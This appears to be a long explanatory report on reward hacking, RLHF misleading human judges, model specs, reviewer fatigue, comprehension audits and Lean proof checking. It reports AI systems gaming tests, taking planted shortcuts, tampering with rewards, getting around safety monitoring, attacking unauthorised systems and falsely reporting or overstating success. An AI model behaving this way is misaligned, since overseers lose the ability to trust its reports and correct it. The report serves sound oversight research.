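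The researchers then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, one model had received further training in reasoning, mostly by reinforcement learning. That training raised the overall rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a similar contrast on a tool-use benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and a version trained with reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

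Part of the increase reflects skill, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the later models had learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over, or whether training in reasoning generally makes exploits easier to find. Repairing the training tasks should help a good deal if the habit carried over, but may help much less if the training in reasoning is responsible.

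*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the models in these tests did not simply misunderstand what people wanted. The researchers asked seven frontier agents to write programs that predict values in a table, and planted an optional shortcut in each task. In one task, records from the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up a user's typical value instead of predicting it. Using this shortcut raises the public score but fails on a hidden set of new users. The researchers judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking.

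In half of the runs, the instructions were only to get the best public score, so an agent that used the shortcut was arguably following them. The other half included a rule warning against such shortcuts, yet the average rate of shortcut use fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the fall came from GPT-5.4, which went from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. For six of the seven agents, the records of at least 88% of the runs that used the shortcut showed that the agent had recognised the problem with its method, so misunderstanding explains little of the behaviour. The rate was only 16.3% on a task with purely random labels, where there was nothing real to learn.

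More specific instructions can work better, though developers can write them only for exploits they have thought of. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in a setting, the rate of exploitation dropped to nearly zero in a sales task but only modestly in coding tasks.

Newer models still have this problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reported that nearly every coding model in a new set of tests had tried to find the answer instead of working it out. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where a human reviewer is most likely to need the agent's help.

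### What a model learns from cheating

A false score on a coding exercise does little harm by itself, but a model rewarded for cheating may behave worse elsewhere, much as training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers to unrelated questions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that rewarding some hacks can lead to more serious misbehaviour.

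Anthropic researchers have since tried this on a larger scale, training a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated security exercises, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch so that it could get the answers. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. That comparison alone cannot separate the effect of cheating from that of so much additional reinforcement learning.

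The model seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of reward-seeking beyond the task at hand. That makes the model less alarming than one with lasting goals of its own, but harder to catch, because it has no incentive to misbehave in ordinary conversations. The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment does not show how Anthropic's released models behave. They consider the experiment a plausible picture of what would happen if a company made no serious effort to prevent and detect reward hacking.

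### Goals in ordinary language

A formula covers only what its designers thought to include, whereas a sentence such as "do not mislead the customer" applies to situations they never considered. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a way to train on such sentences. The developers write a list of principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers train a reward model on those choices and then proceed as in RLHF. In the original version, AI feedback replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

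In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, the public document that sets out its principles, around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open about what it does, help people make their own choices, and take care over the people it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped much of its detailed style guidance at the same time.

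The new version still limits how far a model may rely on its own judgement. Under a "chain of command", OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. Conversations and stored memories can also count as evidence of what people want. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that models should not pursue the benefit of humanity as an independent goal. A model should use its judgement to work out what people want, within the boundaries, and should not replace their aims with ones it considers better.

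Suppose the shop's developer tells the coding agent to get all the tests passing before tonight's release. If the reward counts passing tests, the agent can earn the full reward by deleting the test that simulates a double click. An agent that followed the developer's intent would fix the fault, or report that it couldn't do so in time. A principle of following the developer's intent would also rule out the lookup trick in *BAITBENCH*, even if nobody had described that trick. People can also read a written principle, object to it and change a word, which is hard to do with the parameters of a reward model.

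A document changes a model's behaviour only after someone turns it into examples, comparisons or scores. In Constitutional AI, a model does most of that work, which saves human labour, but the reward model trained on its choices is still a proxy that further training can over-optimize. If the judging model misreads a principle, it can repeat the mistake in thousands of comparisons. People can check a sample of them, but only if they know the right answers themselves.

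It is harder to check whether a system follows broad values than whether it follows a specific rule. Anyone can see whether an answer exceeds a length limit. But to judge whether an agent correctly inferred its developer's wishes in an unforeseen situation, a reviewer has to know what the developer would have wanted, and the developer may not have decided.

The values can also conflict. If the shop's manager tells the customer service agent not to mention last week's double charges, following the manager's intent conflicts with being honest with customers. Worked examples could show how to settle such cases. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases. He still considers the document solid and not very different from the previous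 version.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them on the Spec's principles. The *BAITBENCH* results suggest why this may be difficult. The agents had a clear written rule and usually recognised the problem with the shortcut, yet they took it in more than half of the runs. Training on a principle is stronger than putting a rule in a prompt, but it also rewards a model for whatever its judge approves. A model that has learned to satisfy the judge can therefore earn the same score as one that cares about the principle. The model that Qi and colleagues trained would probably have looked principled in any conversation without a grader.

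## What happens when people cannot judge the work or cannot read it all?

When people misjudge the answers they rate, training favours answers that exploit their mistakes, much as the robot hand learned to fool its evaluators. To measure this in language models, researchers need human judges instead of a second reward model, and tasks for which the researchers already know the right answers.

### Wrong answers that people approve

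In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge work that language models produced before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved an algorithmic problem, and could write tests and run it. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

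The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar answers, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
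| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so training evidently made the wrong answers themselves more convincing.

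In the reading task, both versions made up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original model might also start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout. In the programming task, the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass every test the evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's attempt passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so the evaluators relied more on tests.

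The evaluators spent slightly longer on the model's programs after training than before, 558 seconds on average against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. Reinforcement learning itself was not the cause either, because when the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

The models were small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters each. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The researchers used this rule in place of human verdicts because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, and the rule agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other. The time limits also matter a good deal, because most people would need about a quarter of an hour just to read the passage,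 and the benchmark's right answers came from people who had no time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training exploits judges who are hurried rather than unskilled, though unskilled judges would probably be misled in much the same way.

### When a persuasive wrong answer earns more

Suppose the online shop's agent writes reports on the causes of bugs, and gets one point for each report that a rater approves. Raters check 10% of the reports thoroughly, which always reveals the truth, and judge the rest by how convincing they look. A plain report looks convincing 60% of the time. A report with a confident explanation and precise figures, invented if necessary, looks convincing 90% of the time. The expected rewards are:

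- plain and right: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64
- persuasive and wrong: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- persuasive and right: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91

The agent does best by being both right and persuasive. When it cannot explain a bug, however, training can only make it more persuasive. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that approval rose but correctness did not.

The shop could check more than 23% of reports, at which point the plain right report earns more than the persuasive wrong one. Or it could keep checking 10% and deduct two points whenever a check exposes an error, which lowers the persuasive wrong report's expected reward to 0.61. Both remedies work only if checks reveal the truth. If the raters could not recognise the error even after a thorough check, the wrong report would earn 0.9 and the plain right one 0.6, regardless of the number of checks or the size of the penalty.

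Evidence from newer models is mostly about flattery. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which sycophantic models sided with users more often than people did when judging the same situations, yet users preferred and trusted those models. It also cites a study of real conversations with Claude in which some users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. These findings show that people reward flattery, but they don't measure how much flattery current training adds.

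### Ten thousand changes a day

Even reviewers who can judge the work have limited time. If a company's agents submit 10,000 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 1,667 hours of review every day, or 278 people each reading carefully for six hours. If each change takes half an hour, it needs about 833 people. A team of 20 working the same six hours could spend 43 seconds on each change.

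Anthropic already faces this problem. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

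Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already a bottleneck inside the company. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the company's engineers had missed.

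Where no such bottleneck appears, reviewers may be reading less carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before reviewers miss any particular failure.

### What automation does to the operator

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants, power stations and aircraft where engineers had automated normal operation and left people to watch for trouble and take over when it occurred. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement makes people worse at both tasks.

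Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator needs a current picture of the plant too, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks this picture, and usually needs more skill than normal because something has gone wrong. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never learn those skills.

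Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for trouble for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to monitor a computer installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

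Reviewing code is easier in some respects than monitoring an aircraft, which nobody can pause in flight. A patch doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, and a shop can usually undo a bad one. The half-hour limit comes from watching displays and may not apply to reading. The argument about skill applies better, because a reviewer of an agent's code has to read and debug it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading the code and debugging it, and on average they did not work significantly faster.

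### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command that might do damage. Because each request takes a moment to consider and most of the commands are harmless, people eventually approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking permission for each action, and Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to induce it.

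*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve more of an agent's actions can make the agent less safe, because reviewers get tired. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, one of them malicious. If the reviewer has to check all 300, they are tired by the time they reach the malicious one and have a 30% chance of stopping it. Now suppose software sends the reviewer only the five actions that look riskiest. If those include the malicious one 80% of the time, and the reviewer, now attentive, stops it in 90% of those cases, the harm is prevented 72% of the time. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the software being fairly good at picking out risky actions. If it included the malicious one only 30% of the time, the harm would be prevented 27% of the time, and checking everything would be slightly better.

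Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. Some of it relates closely to overseeing agents, such as a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests. Other evidence is less closely related, such as a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

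Mitchell and colleagues also describe how user fatigue could affect training. If developers train on approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves any confident summary trains the model to produce confident summaries. Those are easier to skim, so the next user checks them less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is being used as a proxy for careful checking. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, and showing that it happens would require records of both users' attention and a model's style over successive rounds of training.

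Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work, then presents all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software notes when review times fall but approval rates do not |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI |
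| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval |

Some of these measures compete for reviewers' limited attention. If recording a view first adds two minutes to each of 10,000 daily changes, reviewers need another 333 hours a day, so a company could do this only for the few most important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and they cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Reviewers who know that software is timing them can also leave a page open without reading it.

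They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, which is the most direct test of whether reviewers are paying attention. Bainbridge warned against a similar practice because an operator who sees more failures will stop trusting the system. Losing trust matters less for a reviewer whose job is to distrust the work, provided the company removes every planted error afterwards.

Such tests would also help interpret statistics that developers already publish. Anthropic reports that over the past year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. The company may well be right, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that disagreement can also fall because people have stopped objecting. Anthropic's interpretation would be much more convincing if staff still caught the planted errors as often as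 before.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent is far more demanding than using a search engine, because the user has to authorise actions as a plan unfolds rather than evaluate a set of results. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. People may therefore find it difficult to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, though experienced users might still learn which few requests deserve a careful look. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs could solve part of the problem, but note that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that a wrong explanation can make a reviewer more willing to accept a bad decision.

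The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in employment, education and border control. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. The article sets no minimum time per decision and no test of whether overseers catch errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and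 neglects how design and working conditions contribute to the bias. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission says they will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

### Examining the people who approve the work

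Bodkin and colleagues propose testing overseers directly. They focus on AI companies that use AI systems to develop their successors. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can do the person's part without understanding the result.

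In a comprehension audit, independent experts with access to the company's systems choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. Different people can answer on different aspects, as long as every important one is covered. The auditors expect the team to know the design, the code and the decisions behind them thoroughly, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can do that reliably.

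The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider suspensions. Individuals face no disciplinary action, partly so that they have less reason to bluff.

Audits are expensive, so the scheme relies on sampling, like spot checks of an agent's patches. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The scheme is therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than one confined to a single team, unless the auditors have clues about where to look.

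Review records from open-source AI projects might give clues about how closely people read code. Bodkin and colleagues compared code reviews from early 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026, across 224 organisations. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Regular contributors who used AI were submitting about three times as much code. These figures suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before but spread them over far more code, although the comment and code figures use different kinds of average. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, because a long, routine change gives a reviewer little to say. Chen and Stratton found that reviews involving agents drew more comments, which is compatible with this finding because a large change can attract more comments in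 total but fewer per line.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's. They concede that if everyone did well, it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were too easy. Auditors could find out which by including some teams that had deliberately approved an agent's work without studying it. Teams might also cram, which is why they would get short notice. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. If agents' work became too complicated for any human expert to explain, teams would fail every audit, and the company would have to choose between stopping the work and abandoning the audits.

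### Mistakes that survive review

A team can understand its work and still be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines how such errors could affect a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) and each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not deliberately sabotaging anything, and argues that the plan could still lead everyone to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

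Some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging the results. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on today's models reveals about a far more capable model. If developers train agents on human approval of such judgements, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice, as with the insecure patches that a judge misses.

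Suppose agents produce 100 flawed results. The flaw is obvious in 80 of them, and reviewers catch 95% of those. It is subtle in the other 20, and reviewers catch 20% of those. They find 80 flaws and miss 20. Training then reduces the flawed results to 30, 6 with obvious flaws and 24 with subtle ones. At the same catch rates, reviewers now find about 10 flaws and still miss about 20. They would see a dramatic improvement in quality even though the number of flaws they miss has barely changed.

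Combining the evidence creates a further problem, even if each study is sound on its own. Suppose a company has ten studies suggesting that a model is safe, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is about 10%. Agents with the same parameters and training data are likely to share assumptions too, and reviewers may not know which ones.

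The argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others. Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on flawed approval makes errors harder to catch, but they used small models and tasks much simpler than research. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own tests of newer models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will pass off failed work as finished. They provide little evidence about undetected errors, because the developers caught all the cases counted, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

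It is also unclear how much alignment research consists of tasks that people judge badly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. According to its discussion section, the results may not extend to open-ended research, and the measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Much useful work may therefore be easy enough to check, while it remains difficult to judge what the work shows as a whole.

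Bowkis and colleagues also claim that agents' errors will be harder to find than human researchers' errors. This is plausible, because an agent may make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. But human researchers also work for the approval of reviewers and employers, and whole fields have held mistaken ideas for decades. Without a measured comparison, the size of the difference is unknown.

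The most important premise is that researchers cannot rely on later experience to correct their mistakes. In most sciences, a wrong result eventually leads to a failed experiment that reveals the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the equivalent of that failed experiment here could be the release of a dangerous system, after which it may be too late. The argument is strong for systems powerful enough to do irreversible harm. It is weaker for earlier models, whose smaller failures can expose a bad method in time if they are visible and somebody has time to investigate them.

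One suggested experiment would quantify part of this dispute. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, helped by agents, would try to find them. The result would show which kinds of review miss which kinds of error. It might not show how often reviewers miss errors left by training, since nobody chose those errors or has a list of them.

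## Which work can be checked without relying on human judgement?

Researchers call a task verifiable if a program can check its result, as with a sum, code that comes with tests, or a formal proof. Fatigue and persuasive writing can affect a human reviewer's judgement, but they don't affect the program's check. A task is open-ended if assessing its result takes judgement, as with a research plan.

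### Rewards that a program can calculate

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the model's output. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the tests.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model without human examples of reasoning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its work in the required format. Its success rate on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The researchers avoided reward models at this stage because they expected the language model to exploit them.

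The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares each attempt's reward r with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 fail, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally and a reliable way to mark its answers.

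Some automated checks are more thorough than others. Comparing only final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess. Tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down, and agents sometimes game them. A formal proof about the online shop's checkout could cover every case at once, showing that no sequence of clicks leads to a second charge. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the shop's software, and somebody has to check that the description matches the software.

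### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have long had to take most of their colleagues' results on trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, as a way to relieve it. In Lean, people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Its main attraction, Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains, is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. With Mathlib loaded, this line states and proves that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number:

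```
theorem double_is_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The statement comes before the `:=` sign and covers every n in ℕ, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. The proof comes after the sign and uses n as r, and `rfl` proves that n + n equals n + n. Lean would reject the proof if it used n + 1 instead.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. De Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export proofs and check them with other programs, which helps guard against mistakes in the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, mentions one such bug. Users also need to confirm that the code doesn't add a convenient axiom or contain `sorry`, Lean's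 placeholder for a missing proof.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. At the start-up Axiom, a model translates a problem into Lean and looks for a proof, a separate checker verifies each step, and mathematicians then write the explanation (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). The model can try thousands of bad ideas without making the final proof less reliable. Its reasons for choosing a step don't affect the proof's reliability either, so hidden reasons are much less of a problem here than with a software patch.

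### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, all written by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

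Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and somebody has to read the other 400 or so. A specialist who spent a week on each would need more than eight working years. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of OpenAI's release, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean-checked proofs are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have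 rejected a step with the wrong sign.

Machine checking is also becoming much quicker and easier. OpenAI obtained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long waves can stay tightly focused, on 18 October and had a Lean version the following day, according to 杨 (*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 2026). *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. The agents' version took 24 days and came to 43.1 million lines. Individual mathematicians can formalise proofs on a smaller scale. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives a basic set of prompts for papers of up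 to 150 pages that rely on nothing outside Mathlib.

### Is it the right theorem?

Liehr and colleagues also warn that Lean certifies only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. An example from Xena looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But ℕ includes zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as properly written but would reject any attempt to prove it.

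Someone would notice that mistake because every attempted proof would fail. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. For example, someone might try to repair the example by requiring a to be positive, but accidentally leave in a condition that a equals zero. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem covers no numbers and a one-line proof would pass.

Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but anyone who assumed it did would have been wrong about roughly one in eight papers.

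An expert can usually compare a short statement with the paper quickly, but this is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. For Axiom's classification theorem, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In Xena's view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left a real group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and no proof could exist. But if a definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and the proof could still succeed.

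Even running the checker can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The human part of checking a proof can still require a lot of expertise, as the work on quantum Yang–Mills theory shows. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI's model proved that it exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Before publication, the company gave the material to a committee of five experts. In early November, the committee was checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal one. It planned to publish the Lean version first and hold back the 1,147 written pages (Lausson,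 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee found a weakness in the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim. The theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. It concluded that, because a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, the difficult question for such a problem is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

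The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Proof checkers don't test for proper credit. Mathematicians had already accused the company of breaking academic norms over results it published in August, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

| Work submitted | What a program can settle | What people still have to check |
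|---|---|---|
| Answer to a problem with a known solution | Whether the two match | The answer key, and the reasoning if it matters |
| Code with tests | Whether it passes those tests | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Proof written in prose | Very little | Every step |
| Lean proof with definitions from Mathlib | Whether the proof is valid | A statement that may be a few lines long |
| Lean proof with new definitions | Whether the proof is valid | The statement and perhaps thousands of lines of definitions |

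Lean mainly reduces the effort a supervisor spends on checking. It also reduces the skill required, because someone who couldn't follow 15,000 pages of argument may be able to follow the definitions. Checking still takes some effort and skill. The Yang–Mills committee, for example, had to include people who knew what a proper statement of the theory should contain.

During training, a model rewarded for every proof the kernel accepts can earn the reward by weakening the statement it was asked to prove. Developers can prevent this by fixing the statement in advance and letting the model write only the proof. A system like Axiom's, which also translates the problem into a formal statement, needs a separate check on the translation.

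### Research without an answer key

Most research questions have no agreed formal statement to prove. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI systems that would match a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could measure the shortfall because it had the human method for comparison. Someone using a model to look for a new method would have no such comparison, and might have to rely largely on the write-up.

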